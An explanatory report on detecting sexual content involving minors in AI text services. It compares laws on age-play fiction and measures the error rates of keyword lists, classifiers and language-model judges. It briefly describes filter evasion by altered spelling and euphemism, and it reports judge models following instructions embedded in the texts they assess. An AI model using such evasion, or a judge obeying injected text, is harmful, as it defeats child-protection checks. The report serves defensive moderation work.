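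The defence argued that the character was 18, so the book described two adults playing a game. Magistrate Bree Chisholm rejected this argument and found Mastrosa guilty in February 2026. She acknowledged the stated age but concluded that the book's descriptions of the character left the reader picturing a man's sexual activity with a young child. On this reasoning, a character's stated age is one piece of evidence about how old she is, and the rest of the writing can outweigh it.

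The court sentenced Mastrosa in April 2026. A person convicted in the Local Court can appeal to the District Court, which reconsiders the evidence for itself.

The Sydney conviction appears inconsistent with the English exclusion. The Home Office gives an adult in a nappy pretending to be a baby as an example of something that should remain legal, while the Sydney case concerned a novel about an adult who roleplays as a toddler. The outcomes differ partly because the two legislatures wrote different tests. Under English law, the test is whether the pretence is believable, while the New South Wales statute has no exclusion for unbelievable pretence.

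The medium also matters. A film's viewer can see an adult's body throughout, so it is fanciful to think the performer is a baby. A novel's reader has only the description. If page after page gives a character a toddler's speech, clothes and behaviour, the reader may stop imagining an adult at all, even if an early chapter mentions that she is 18. The same applies to a chatbot story, so for text services the Sydney case may be a better guide than the English exclusion to how a reader will react.

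The magistrate's decision is weak authority. It does not bind other courts, even in New South Wales. It also concerned one book as a whole, so it does not establish that every story with adult age-play is illegal there, or how much childlike description is enough to make one illegal.

### The United States

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed states to ban sexual images of real children without proving them obscene, mainly because producing them involves abuse. The Court added that a filmmaker who needed such a scene could use an adult who looked younger.

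The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 extended the federal ban on child pornography to any image that "appears to be" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct, and to any image advertised or described in a way that "conveys the impression" of one. The Supreme Court struck down both provisions in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that the "appears to be" provision banned speech that recorded no crime and created no victims by its production. He cited *Traffic* and *American Beauty* in explaining that it would have reached mainstream films in which adult actors play teenagers.

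The American government had argued that such images encourage paedophiles and can help them groom children, which is close to the evidence the Home Office offered in 2026. Kennedy answered for the court that the causal link was "contingent and indirect", and that a mere tendency to encourage crime is not enough reason to ban speech. Justice O'Connor disagreed with the majority about computer-generated images but agreed with it about young-looking adults.

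The ruling on "conveys the impression" is directly relevant to youth-coded titles. Under that provision, one seller's misleading description would have made a film illegal for everyone who later possessed it, including people who had no part in the marketing. The Court rejected this. English law now allows a title to be considered, but only if it is part of the information that the defendant has or publishes, which avoids the worst of the problem.

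Congress responded in 2003 with narrower rules. One makes it a crime to offer or request material in a way that shows the speaker believes, or wants someone else to believe, that it depicts a real child. The Supreme Court upheld that rule in *United States v. Williams* (2008). Using "teen" to look for videos of 19-year-olds is therefore not an offence under this rule, but using it in the belief that it will produce images of real minors may be.

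Text without pictures falls under obscenity law. The Supreme Court set the three-part test in *Miller v. California* (1973): the average person, applying community standards, must find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest; the work must describe sexual conduct in a patently offensive way; and the work as a whole must lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The Court confirmed the same day, in *Kaplan v. California*, that a book with no illustrations can be obscene.

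Prosecutions for text alone are rare. Karen Fletcher, who ran a website of stories about the sexual abuse of children, pleaded guilty to federal obscenity charges in 2008 and received probation with a period of home detention. A judge convicted Frank McCoy over similar stories, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2015. These cases show that an American writer can be convicted for fiction, but both concerned stories about young children, so they are little guide to how a court would treat a story about adults engaged in age-play. The *Miller* test has no age element, so a stated age of 18 would not be a defence, but a jury could consider it as one feature of the work.

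### Canada

Canada's leading case, *R v Sharpe* (2001), concerned a man charged with possessing photographs and stories. At the time, the Criminal Code defined child pornography to include visual material showing a person who "is or is depicted as being" under 18, and written material that "advocates or counsels" an illegal sexual act with someone under 18. Bertin's amendment used the same two verbs.

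Chief Justice McLachlin, for the majority, upheld the ban on possession but interpreted it narrowly. Whether an image depicts someone as under 18 depends on how a reasonable observer would see it, and the person can be imaginary. Written material "advocates or counsels" only if, viewed objectively, it actively encourages the offence, so description alone is not enough. She interpreted the artistic merit defence generously and added two exceptions, one for works that people create alone and keep to themselves, and another for private recordings of lawful sexual activity, which resembles the English defence for participants.

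The Canadian court's position on harm fell between those of the American majority and the Home Office. It accepted a reasoned apprehension of harm, without requiring scientific proof that possession leads to abuse. But it considered the kinds of material separately, and found the risk from private writings too small to justify limiting free expression. When Sharpe was tried again in 2002, the judge convicted him over photographs but acquitted him over the stories, finding that they did not advocate abuse and had some artistic merit.

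In 2005, Canada's Parliament widened the definition of child pornography to include writing whose "dominant characteristic" is the description, for a sexual purpose, of illegal sexual activity with someone under 18. It also replaced the defence of artistic merit with one that requires a legitimate purpose and no undue risk of harm to minors. Quebec prosecutors later charged Yvan Godbout under the wider definition over a horror novel that contained a scene of a father abusing his daughter. A judge acquitted him in 2020 and ruled that parts of the provisions on written material were unconstitutional.

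*Sharpe* and Godbout's case both concerned writing about children, so neither settles how Canadian law treats a written character who is 18 and pretends to be younger. The written-material provision, read literally, does not cover such a character, because sex between two consenting adults is not an offence. A prosecutor could argue, as in Sydney, that the character is really a child despite the stated age.

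### What a reader has to judge

| Law | Applies to text | Question for the reader | Effect of a stated age of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, section 67H | No | Would a reasonable person think that someone is under 16 or pretending to be, and is the pretence believable? | Evidence only |
| New South Wales, child abuse material | Yes | Does someone appear or seem implied to be a child, and would reasonable people find the material offensive? | Evidence only; outweighed in Mastrosa's case |
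| US, obscenity | Yes | Is the whole work prurient, patently offensive and without serious value? | No separate effect |
| Canada, visual material | No | Would a reasonable observer see the person as depicted as under 18? | Evidence only |
| Canada, written material | Yes | Does the work encourage illegal sex with someone under 18, or mainly describe it for a sexual purpose? | Unsettled |

A word list can't resolve any of these questions. The word "toddler" would appear both in a description of the video that the Home Office wants to leave alone and in a review of the novel that led to a conviction. A list can match "18", but in most of these tests the number is only one piece of evidence. A match on "uniform" doesn't show whether the uniform is the only marker of childhood, so a reader has to check for others. The American and Canadian tests also depend on the purpose and value of a whole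 work, and descriptions of *Traffic* and a pornographic film might contain all the same youth-coded words.

A longer keyword list would not help, because these laws attach no fixed consequence to any word. A classifier or language-model judge can use the rest of a passage as context, but it would also have to apply the right country's test, and a short prompt seldom contains enough of the work for that. Under the *Miller* test, courts judge the work as a whole, which does not yet exist when a user types the first line of a roleplay.

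Court cases are of limited use for calibration. Police and prosecutors choose which texts to pursue, usually after a complaint, so reported cases over-represent the worst material and authors who happened to be reported. A handful of convictions is too few to establish what share of age-play stories would be illegal, or how a court would rule on an ordinary one. Acquittals are just as hard to generalise from. Sharpe's, for example, depended partly on a defence that Parliament has since replaced.

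A company can avoid some of this uncertainty by adopting a rule stricter than any of these laws, as OpenAI has done with its ban on sexual content about fictional minors. But someone must still decide whether an 18-year-old who talks and acts like a toddler is a fictional minor, which is the question the magistrate in Sydney faced.

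## Measured error rates of keyword matching

Keyword rules can be accurate on one collection of texts and nearly useless on another, depending on how often permitted texts contain the listed words. When researchers tested hand-written rules on searches in a file-sharing network, fewer than 2% of the flagged searches were innocent. A list that caught the same share of violating prompts on an adult service could be wrong about more than 95% of the prompts it flagged.

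### Rules for file-sharing searches

Latapy, Magnien and Fournier (2012), in *Quantifying Paedophile Activity in a Large P2P System*, set out to count searches for child abuse material on eDonkey, then one of the largest peer-to-peer networks (systems in which users copy files directly from each other's computers). An eDonkey user types keywords, and a server replies with a list of files, typically those whose names contain the words. The researchers recorded 107,226,021 searches on one server over ten weeks in 2007, and 205,228,820 on another over 28 weeks in 2009. They could not observe downloads, so a violating query here is a search for sexual material about children, whether or not it found any.

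Their tool flags a query if it meets any of four conditions:

- It contains a specialist word, one that investigators say has no other use on file-sharing networks.
- It contains a word for a child and a sexual word.
- It contains a family word for a parent, a family word for a child and a sexual word.
- It gives an age under 17 and also contains either a sexual word or a word for a child.

The researchers based the first version on several years of work with police. They then corrected the mistakes they found in the results and repeated the process until further changes made almost no difference. Most of the words are English, with common translations into French, German, Spanish and Italian. Adjustments of this kind could not remove some errors, such as matching a search for a Destiny's Child song with a sexual word in its title.

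### How the researchers measured the errors

Latapy and colleagues drew 3,000 queries from the 2007 data and asked 21 specialists to judge them. Most worked for police bodies, including Europol, or for child-protection organisations such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. They could rate a query as paedophile, probably paedophile, probably not paedophile or not paedophile, or answer that they didn't know. Each specialist judged at least 300 queries, and each query had 14 judgements on average. The specialists mostly agreed. For 2,308 of the 3,000 queries, the share on one side exceeded the share on the other by more than 80 percentage points.

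The sample included 1,000 queries that the tool had flagged, a third of the total. The experts found that 15 of them (1.5%) were not violating. The researchers had left out flagged queries that were a single specialist word, which they counted as correctly flagged without asking anyone. Including those lowers the error rate among flagged queries to 1.39%.

Misses are harder to measure because violating queries are rare. Another third of the sample came from queries that the tool had not flagged, and only one of those 1,000 was violating, which is far too few to estimate a rate. To find a couple of hundred misses this way, the experts would have had to read roughly 300,000 queries.

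The researchers looked for misses where they were likely to be common. For each flagged query, they took the previous and next queries from the same internet address, excluding any more than two hours away. These neighbouring queries probably came from the same person, still looking for the same thing. Of the 1,000 neighbours in the sample, 754 were violating, and the tool had failed to flag 185 of those, a miss rate of 24.5%.

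The true miss rate is probably higher. The neighbour sample includes only queries from people who also typed something the rules caught. People tend to reuse their own vocabulary, so someone who doesn't use a listed word in one query may never use one, and none of their queries would be in the sample. The researchers expected 24.5% to be reasonably close to the truth and thought 50% would be a huge overestimate, but the sample can't confirm either judgement because it excludes the people whose queries would raise the rate.

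The privacy measures hid some misses too. Before applying the rules, the researchers deleted every word that came from fewer than 50 internet addresses, to keep names and phone numbers out of the data. This would also have deleted rare misspellings and private code words. A query made up entirely of such words would have disappeared from the dataset, so it could not be counted as a miss. The 24.5% rate therefore applies to people who used fairly common words.

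### The 2007 figures per million

The tool flagged 207,340 queries in the 2007 data, or about 1,934 per million. If 1.39% of these were wrong, 27 were innocent and 1,907 were violating. Those 1,907 are 75.5% of all the violating queries, so the total is

1,934 × (1 − 0.0139) / (1 − 0.245) ≈ 2,526 per million,

and the tool missed about 619 of them. Roughly one search in 400 was violating. With a miss rate of 50%, the number missed would rise to about 1,907 per million.

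Nearly 997,500 of every million searches were permitted, and the rules wrongly flagged 27 of them, or fewer than 0.003%. On the 2009 data, the tool flagged almost the same share of searches, slightly over 0.19%. The experts did not assess any of those, but the researchers checked by hand that the results looked similar.

### The same recall on an adult service

Suppose an adult service receives 1,000,000 sexual prompts, of which 2,500 break its rules. Its keyword list catches 75.5% of those 2,500, the same recall measured on eDonkey, but it also matches 5% of the permitted prompts. The service and all its numbers except the recall are invented.

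| Per million texts | eDonkey searches, 2007 | Invented adult service |
|---|---|---|
| Violating | 2,526 | 2,500 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,907 | 1,888 |
| Missed | 619 | 612 |
| Wrongly flagged | 27 | 49,875 |
| Precision | 98.6% | 3.6% |

The two columns differ mainly in the number of wrongly flagged texts. The service flags 51,763 prompts to catch 1,888 violating ones, so about 27 of every 28 flags are mistakes. For half of its flags to be correct, the list would have to match no more than about 0.19% of permitted prompts, or one in 530. If it matched 1% of them, only 16% of its flags would be correct.

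A figure of 5% is plausible for a list that includes common youth-coded words. "Teen" alone appeared in the equivalent of 7.7% of the pornography titles that Vera-Gray and colleagues collected. A list limited to specialist words would match far fewer permitted prompts but would miss violating prompts written in ordinary language.

A test on real file names suggests that the example, if anything, overstates how well keyword matching works. *iCOP*, a 2014 paper by Peersman, Schulze and colleagues, describes software that helps police find new abuse files on file-sharing networks by reading the file names. The test used 268 names of abuse files from closed court cases and 10,000 names of files from legal pornography sites. One version of the classifier used only word lists: an extended copy of the eDonkey project's list of specialist words, plus sexual words, words for children and words for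 relatives. It found 21.3% of the abuse files (about 57) with a precision of 5.7%, wrongly flagging about 940 of the legal files.

This test differs somewhat from the eDonkey one. One used file names and the other searches, 268 is a small number, and here a trained model weighed the word matches instead of applying fixed rules. Still, the word lists were closely related, and the error rate on permitted texts rose from under 0.003% to 9.4% when those texts were pornography.

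### Why results from search logs do not transfer to roleplay

Three of the four eDonkey rules combine two or more kinds of word, usually including a sexual one. On a network where people also look for music, films and software, requiring a sexual word removes nearly all the innocent uses of "child". On a service for erotica, every prompt is already sexual, so a rule that requires both a child word and a sexual word in effect tests only for the child word.

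The specialist words also helped. They appeared in 1,003 of the 3,000 queries in the eDonkey sample. The tool flags any query containing one, so they account for nearly two-thirds of the roughly 1,570 flagged queries that the experts read. The other rules also did well, since they were right about 96% of the time even if they caused all 15 errors. A combination rule can therefore be very precise on general searches. This gave Latapy and colleagues some reason to recommend their tool for search engines, but their results do not support using it on a service where most of the permitted traffic is sexual.

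Recall is likely to change as well, and 75.5% is a generous assumption for prompts. People who share files tend to settle on a common vocabulary, because anyone searching for a file has to guess the words in its name. A chatbot user can describe a child in any words the model can interpret, including ones no other user has chosen.

Longer texts are also more likely to be blocked by mistake, and a roleplay can run to thousands of words. Suppose that 1% of 100-word passages in permitted adult fiction contain a listed word. If the passages were independent, 18% of 2,000-word stories would contain at least one, and a rule that was tolerable on single messages could block those stories.

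An operator can avoid this by checking each message separately, but then the rule misses anything spread across several. A user might give a character's age in the first message and begin a sex scene in the twentieth. A filter that checks the whole conversation can match the two, but it will also match many more pairs of unrelated words. The eDonkey experts had a similar problem with ambiguous queries, and they found it very helpful to see what the same address had searched for before and after.

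### Words inside other words

Matching a list entry inside longer words is a well-known source of false positives, and Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) have measured its effect. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, they tested ways of removing pictures of children from the training data of image generators. The hope is that a model that has never learned what children look like cannot combine them with adult sexual content. One method searches the captions for child-related words. The researchers tried it on ordinary web images labeled by human annotators, of which 1,675 showed a child and 8,262 did not.

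| Words on the list | Matching | Images of children found | Other images wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Whole words | 10.6% | 0.3% | 88.1% |
| 211 | Whole words | 39.5% | 3.6% | 69.0% |
| 211 | Inside words | 40.9% | 6.9% | 54.5% |
| 556 | Whole words | 46.0% | 6.7% | 58.3% |

Recall is low partly because the labels describe the picture, so a caption that never mentions the child counts as a miss even though no word list could have caught it. The differences between the rows are more informative than the recall figures themselves.

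With the 211-word list, matching keywords inside longer words found about 23 more images of children and wrongly flagged about 270 other images, or roughly twelve new errors for each new hit. Lengthening the list to 556 words while still matching only whole words gave a better ratio, with about 109 new hits and 256 new errors. Creţu and colleagues mention that "brat" matches "celebration". Their longest list also contains "lad", "tot" and "son", which match "salad", "total" and "person", and no erotica service could use a rule that flagged the word "person".

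Even whole-word matching depends on what the words usually mean in a given kind of text. The shorter list includes "girl", "baby" and "teen" because captions often use them for people under 18, but in adult erotica, "girl" and "baby" are common words for a lover.

### Ambiguous numbers

Ages are especially prone to this error, because "8-year-old" is part of "18-year-old". The longest list that Creţu and colleagues tested includes every age from 1 to 17 in this form, so matching inside words would also flag a prompt about a "28-year-old" woman. On an adult service, the rule would tend to block prompts in which the user stated that a character was an adult. Matching whole numbers fixes this problem.

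A match on an age does not show what the number refers to. Latapy and colleagues noticed that ages also appear in innocent searches, such as those for children's computer games, so they required a second word before flagging an age. But that second word could be a word for a child, so a search for games for six-year-old children would presumably be flagged without being sexual. Such searches were too rare on eDonkey to cause many false matches. Parents use general chatbots much more often for everyday questions, and the same rule could flag a request for birthday party ideas for a six-year-old child.

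The eDonkey tool worked without ages above 16 because the researchers had deleted all larger numbers, which were common in innocent queries and could identify people. Its age rule therefore can't catch a search for a 17-year-old or recognize that a character is 25, and a prompt filter needs to do both.

### How lists age

Keywords can stop being useful over time. Peersman and colleagues point out that the vocabulary for sharing abuse material changes as the police learn it, but they do not measure how quickly.

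The eDonkey data weakly suggest that vocabulary did not change suddenly between 2007 and 2009. Rules that the researchers wrote using the 2007 searches flagged almost the same share of searches in 2009, and a sudden change would probably have reduced that share. But the second set came from a different server, and the rules could have flagged a stable number of searches while missing more, if there were more violating searches in total. The *iCOP* word lists had a recall of 21.3% in 2014, much lower than the 75.5% on eDonkey. Ageing of the lists might partly explain the difference, but it might equally be because people name files differently from how they search for them.

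A keyword list can also produce more false positives over time. If a band, film or game takes a listed word as its name, the word gains an innocent use, and the filter will flag fans' prompts that mention it. An entry that had perfect precision when someone added it may therefore need to come off the list later.

Latapy and colleagues published their tool, its word lists and their data, so other researchers can check them for errors. Outsiders can't check the lists that operators keep secret.

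The neighbour method could help an operator keep a list up to date. If reviewers read the messages a user sent shortly before or after a flagged one, they will find some violating messages that contain no listed word and can see what the list is missing. The method covers only users whom the list has caught at least once, so an operator still needs user reports or some other source to learn about everyone else.

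### Altered spellings

People can evade a keyword list by altering a word's spelling while keeping it readable. Defenders can normalise the text before matching it or accept approximate matches. Both methods catch some disguised words but also cause harmless words to match the list.

| Step | What it recovers | Innocent text it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Removing capitals and accents | Words with unusual capitals or stray accents | Spanish "años" (years) becomes "anos", an anatomical word |
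| Removing spaces and punctuation | Words that someone has broken up | "Book idea" then contains "kid" |
| Collapsing repeated letters | Words that someone has stretched | "Teen" becomes "ten", so the number matches |
| Turning look-alike digits and symbols into letters | Words with substituted characters | Product codes and passwords; it also destroys real ages |
| Accepting one changed letter | Most single-letter misspellings | "Teen" matches "seen", "then" and "ten" |

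The Spanish example shows how such errors can combine. A sentence that says a boy is eight years old contains an age and, once the software removes the accents, a word that could well be on a list of sexual terms. A rule that looks for both would flag a parent's message. The eDonkey researchers removed accents and covered Spanish, so their tool could have made this error if its list included the word.

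An operator can reduce the harm by keeping the original text alongside the normalised version. If a match appears only after normalisation, the system can send the prompt for a second check instead of blocking it. Keeping the original also preserves the ages, which the filter needs for other rules.

Approximate matching usually relies on edit distance, the number of single-letter insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one word into another. It works much better for long words than for short ones. English has so many short words that an entry such as "kid" is one edit from "did", "kit" and "kind", and almost any story will contain at least one of them. "Schoolgirl" is one edit from almost no other word except its plural. It therefore makes sense to allow approximate matches for long entries and require exact ones for short entries, although this misses misspellings of the short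 words.

Creţu and colleagues took a more cautious approach. They searched their own datasets for words within one or two edits of five common terms ("girl", "boy", "baby", "child" and "kid") and their plurals, then added misspellings to the list as separate entries. A person can check each variant on a fixed list and reject those that are ordinary words, but the list includes only spellings that someone has already used. The researchers did not test the list with and without the misspellings, so their results do not show how much the additions helped.

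There is little direct evidence of how well normalisation recovers deliberately disguised text. Peersman and colleagues discuss earlier work in which Panchenko, Beaufort and Fairon applied text-message normalisation to file names and did well at separating pornographic from non-pornographic names. But Peersman and colleagues found the approach ineffective on real names of abuse files, which contained too many spelling variations. Text-message methods are designed for writers who want everyone to understand them, unlike the people who name these files.

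### Euphemisms

A euphemism is harder to filter than a misspelling because it is a correctly spelled word. If a group agrees that "umbrella" stands for something else, normalisation leaves the word unchanged. The operator can add "umbrella" to the blocklist, but the filter will then also block harmless stories that mention umbrellas, and the group can quickly switch to another word.

The surrounding text is usually the only clue. Al-Nabki, Fidalgo and colleagues (2020), in *Short Text Classification Approach to Identify Child Sexual Exploitation Material*, describe a similar pattern in the folder names on computers seized by Spanish police. Many of the names contained no explicit words and seemed harmless individually, and only the whole sequence of folders suggested what was in them. A combination rule can represent such a pattern if somebody has noticed it. But there are an enormous number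 of possible combinations, most of them innocent, so researchers have turned to models that learn the patterns from examples.

### Classifiers for file names and paths

File names are short, often misspelt and give little context, so they are a useful test of what a trained model adds to a keyword list. Most of these models learn from short runs of characters rather than whole words. If someone changes one letter of a long word, several of its three-letter sequences stay the same, and the model can still recognise them.

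On the *iCOP* file names, word lists achieved 21.3% recall and 5.7% precision, while character sequences achieved 62.3% recall and 89.8% precision. Adding the word lists to the character sequences raised recall by about four percentage points, to 66.1%, with almost no change in precision.

That precision would be much lower where violations are rarer. Peersman and colleagues also tested the classifier on 40,000 abuse names and 40,000 legal pornographic ones, and reported a precision of 92.9% and a recall of 52.5%, which works out to wrongly flagging about 4% of the legal names. If only 0.25% of the names had been violating, as in the invented adult service, its precision would have been about 3%.

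Later studies report higher scores, often on easier comparisons. Al-Nabki, Fidalgo and colleagues (2020), in *File Name Classification Approach to Identify Child Sexual Abuse*, reached a recall of 78% for abuse files with a neural network. In their work on short texts, the same group reached 97% recall and 90% precision with a simpler model and a larger collection. But the harmless names in that collection came from a reference library of software files. Abuse files are much easier to tell from program files than from adult pornography, so the 97% is weak evidence of how the model would perform on an adult service.

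The same study found that some errors came from the random names of letters and digits that many cameras and programs give files. By chance, these names can contain a fragment that looks like an age or part of a sexual word. The researchers added two simplified versions of each name, one showing only where letters alternated with other characters and one recording the type of each character. They also replaced digits and punctuation with placeholders. Together, these changes raised precision on abuse files from 84% to 90% and recall from 95% to 97%. (The labels in the study's table appear to be swapped, so the figures here are matched to classes by size.) The placeholders alone accounted for only two points of the gain in precision and none of the gain in recall, and they make the ages 15 and 25 look identical.

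*Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pereira, Dodhia and colleagues, 2020) used 1,010,000 file paths (folder names plus the file name) from 55,312 storage systems. It kept all the paths from each system together so that no model was tested on an owner whose habits it had already learned. Among the models that used whole words, the highest recall was 85.9%, with 87.5% precision. A neural network that processed paths character by character reached 94.3% recall and 93.8% precision.

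About 86% of the violating paths in that collection carried a label for exploitative material or material in which age was difficult to determine, so the network learned mainly from a broad and uncertain category. It may have become good at predicting how investigators label borderline files, which is useful to them but is not the same as finding confirmed abuse.

The researchers also altered the violating paths to test whether the models would still recognise them. When they changed 15% of the characters at random, the network's recall fell by about seven percentage points. At 20%, it fell by about ten points but stayed above 80%. Changing only the most informative words, up to four in each path, made little difference. These results are encouraging, but the simulated opponent could not see the model's answers, whereas a real chatbot user learns at once whether a prompt has worked and can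 try again.

One of the word-fragment models caught more violating paths after the random changes. This suggests that garbling the text raised the model's scores, so it would probably raise the scores of innocent paths too. Pereira and colleagues altered only violating paths, so they could not measure the effect on innocent ones.

The researchers also tested the network on harmless paths from public web pages, and the results show that a model's error rate in one setting may not hold in another. The network's precision and recall on the original collection imply that it wrongly flagged about 2.5% of harmless paths there. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it wrongly flagged 3% of the Windows paths from the web but 24% of the Linux paths. Linux has no connection with abuse, but the folders had different names from those in the training data. Raising the threshold to 0.85 cut the error rates to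 0.5% for Windows and 2% for Linux, but the researchers did not report how many violating paths the network would then miss.

Names are also useful to a filter only if they describe the contents. Westlake and Guerra (2023), in *Using file and folder naming and structuring to improve automated detection*, traced 162 known abuse images across 988 websites on the dark web, which people reach through anonymising software. The pages that displayed the images had explicit names, often with words that suggested youth or incest. Guerra's related thesis, *Crawling the Dark Web* (2023), found that the image files themselves frequently had innocuous names, which would give a filter that read only file names nothing to match.

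A prompt cannot be quite as uninformative as a file name. An image file can have any name because its content is in the image, but a chatbot or image generator has only the user's words to work from. For a prompt to produce sexual content about a minor, something in the conversation usually has to indicate that this is what the user wants, even if none of the words are on a keyword list.

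## Tests of text classifiers and language-model judges

A trained classifier or a language-model judge can use context that a keyword list ignores. Public tests rarely show how well either uses context to tell whether a youth-coded word refers to an adult or a child. In 2022, OpenAI published a score for sexual content involving minors, but many later results average this category with others.

### How a classifier learns the category

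*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the classifier behind a moderation service that OpenAI offered to developers. The classifier gives a text eight scores, including one for sexual content in general and another for sexual content involving minors. The researchers treated medical and sex-education material as acceptable, so the classifier had to learn to distinguish texts that mention sex from prohibited sexual content.

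The classifier learned from texts that human annotators had labelled. Vague instructions made the labels inconsistent, so the researchers held regular sessions on borderline cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards. To find wrong labels, they split the training data in two, trained a model on each half and had it score the other half. They flagged the texts where a model disagreed with the label, then checked some of them. If more than 30% of the checked texts had wrong labels, annotators relabelled all the flagged texts.

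Violating examples were scarce. In random samples of OpenAI's traffic, 1.49% of texts were sexual and 0.24% were sexual and involved minors. At a rate of 0.24%, annotators would have to read more than 400,000 texts to find 1,000 examples. The researchers therefore used active learning, in which the current model's scores help determine what people label next. They mixed random texts with texts that scored highly and texts that scored near 0.5, where the model was uncertain. This raised the share involving minors to 2.42%, about ten times as high, though that was the smallest improvement among the eight categories.

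Active learning tends to miss violating texts that the model confidently scores as harmless, because they can enter the training data only through the random portion, where such texts are rare. If the model has never learned that a particular setting implies a child, it will probably keep missing that setting for some time.

In the invented adult service used earlier to illustrate keyword errors, 0.25% of sexual prompts were violating. The 0.24% in OpenAI's sample is a share of all texts, and about one in six of the sexual texts involved minors. If one in six sexual prompts on the invented service were violating, the same keyword list would have a precision of about 75% instead of 3.6%. The one-in-six share is a shaky estimate for any particular service because the sample was small and came from one company's traffic in 2022 or earlier. Each round of the experiment added only about 2,000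 texts, so the 0.24% probably represents about 14 texts over three rounds.

### Synthetic examples

Developers can also have a language model write the missing examples. For categories with almost no data, Markov and colleagues filled in templates with details such as the narrator, the type of text and a word to include, then had GPT-3 write the passage. For rare subcategories, they gave the model existing violating examples and asked for more. Annotators then labelled the results.

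The classifier got worse when the researchers added large amounts of synthetic text and assumed that each passage matched the instructions used to generate it. A passage generated to violate the policy might not violate it, and the classifier would then learn the wrong label.

Contrasting examples would be the most useful synthetic data for youth-coded words. An early version of the classifier rated "black women" as hateful with high confidence because such phrases had appeared mostly in hateful training examples. The researchers wrote sentence templates and filled them with either a group of people or an object, so that the same insult appeared about Latinos and about a black blanket. Neither the insult nor the group's name was then enough to identify hate, so the classifier had to use the combination of words. A developer could do the same for "schoolgirl" by writing passages that differ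 only in whether the word describes an adult's costume or a pupil.

### How well the 2022 classifier did

Markov and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at each threshold. A perfect classifier has an area of 1, and one that guesses at random has an area roughly equal to the base rate.

| Test | Sexual content | Sexual content involving minors |
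|---|---|---|
| Public data, final classifier | 0.970 | 0.764 |
| OpenAI traffic, after training on public data | 0.698 | 0.592 |
| The same, with 69,000 synthetic examples added | 0.726 | 0.779 |
| The same, with 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's traffic also added | 0.943 | 0.911 |

On the public data, the classifier was much better at recognising sexual content than at recognising when it involved a minor, possibly because texts usually make sexual content explicit but often don't state age. On OpenAI's own traffic, this difference nearly disappeared once the training data included texts from that traffic. A classifier trained elsewhere will therefore probably do worse on an operator's service until it is also trained on labelled prompts from that service.

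An area of 0.764 summarises the classifier's performance across every possible threshold. It doesn't mean that the classifier was right 76% of the time, or show how many permitted texts it would block at the threshold an operator uses. The area also depends on how common violations were in the test. If the roughly 5,500 texts in the validation set from OpenAI's traffic were a random sample, only about 13 would have involved minors, and a few unusual texts could have changed the result noticeably.

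### Which words produce the score

Markov and colleagues also checked whether the classifier relied on sensible words. They removed words and word fragments from training texts one at a time, as long as the score stayed at 0.8 or above. On average this cut a text from 722 characters to 16. They compared the remaining fragments with keyword rules and other companies' classifiers, and concluded that about 97% were unsafe. The rest included punctuation marks, long passages the model had apparently memorised, and pieces of deliberately misspelt words.

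This is fairly reassuring for hate speech but much less so for youth-coded words. Sixteen characters is two or three words. If a long story keeps its high score when cut down to "schoolgirl" and a sexual word, the classifier has found the relevant words but isn't using the rest of the story, which might explain that the schoolgirl is a 30-year-old in a costume. Checking the fragments against keyword rules can't detect this problem, because those rules would make the same mistake. The researchers did not report the check separately for sexual content involving minors.

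They did find that the classifier tended to give higher sexual scores to texts containing the word "her". This bias matters here because most youth-coded genre labels describe girls or women, so prompts with these labels will often contain "her".

### Judges that read a written policy

A conventional classifier learns its categories during training, so an operator who wants to redefine "minor" has to label new examples. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* contrasts these classifiers with models that apply a policy the operator writes. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a judge of this second type, in October 2025. An operator can specify, for instance, that a character's stated age counts unless the rest of the text describes a child, and can change that rule the same day.

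In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the test gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. By this measure, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b was correct on 46.3% of test inputs, and Safety Reasoner, the company's internal judge, on 52.2%. With ten policies and independent errors, a judge that was right 92.6% of the time on each policy would also score about 46%. OpenAI did not report how many policies it used, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown.

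The same document includes scores of 0.990 for "sexual/minors". These measure how often the model avoided producing unsafe content when testers used it as a chatbot, a use OpenAI advises against. A reader could easily mistake them for the judge's accuracy at recognising such content.

A judge's stated reasons for its decisions are not always reliable. OpenAI warns that the model's written reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it is applying.

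Judges may also follow instructions contained in the texts they read. In one chatbot test, a user's message was designed to make the model produce a phrase that its operator had forbidden. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%. These rates may not apply to moderation, since the test did not involve classifying content, but a moderation judge also has to read whatever the user has written.

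*Shieldstral* (2026) describes a smaller model that works between these two designs. The operator supplies a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence, and the model answers in one step without writing out its reasoning. It calculates one raw value for "yes" and another for "no", and converts them into a score:

score = *e*^yes / (*e*^yes + *e*^no).

The score is 0.73 if the value for "yes" is higher by 1, and 0.95 if it is higher by 3. The model treats anything above 0.5 as a "yes". According to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, Meta's safety model also gets its score from the probability of the first word fragment in its answer. An operator can move the threshold for either model. With Shieldstral, the operator can also change the instructions, because the developers trained it on instructions for strict, moderate or lenient judgements.

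To make Shieldstral's answers depend on the question, its developers trained it on the same text paired with both matching and non-matching questions, so the model could not succeed just by recognising harmful text. They also used another language model to check existing labels, and deleted examples where the two disagreed. This removes mistakes, but it can also remove valuable examples. If the checking model labelled every schoolgirl as a child, correctly labelled texts about adults described as schoolgirls would be deleted, though they could have taught Shieldstral the distinction.

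### Combining a classifier with a judge

A judge that reasons about each text is slow and expensive to run. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its judge, Safety Reasoner, will assess, and sometimes runs the judge in the background while the user carries on. It found that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI thinks a reasoning judge works better when a subject is nuanced or a developer has too few examples to train a classifier.

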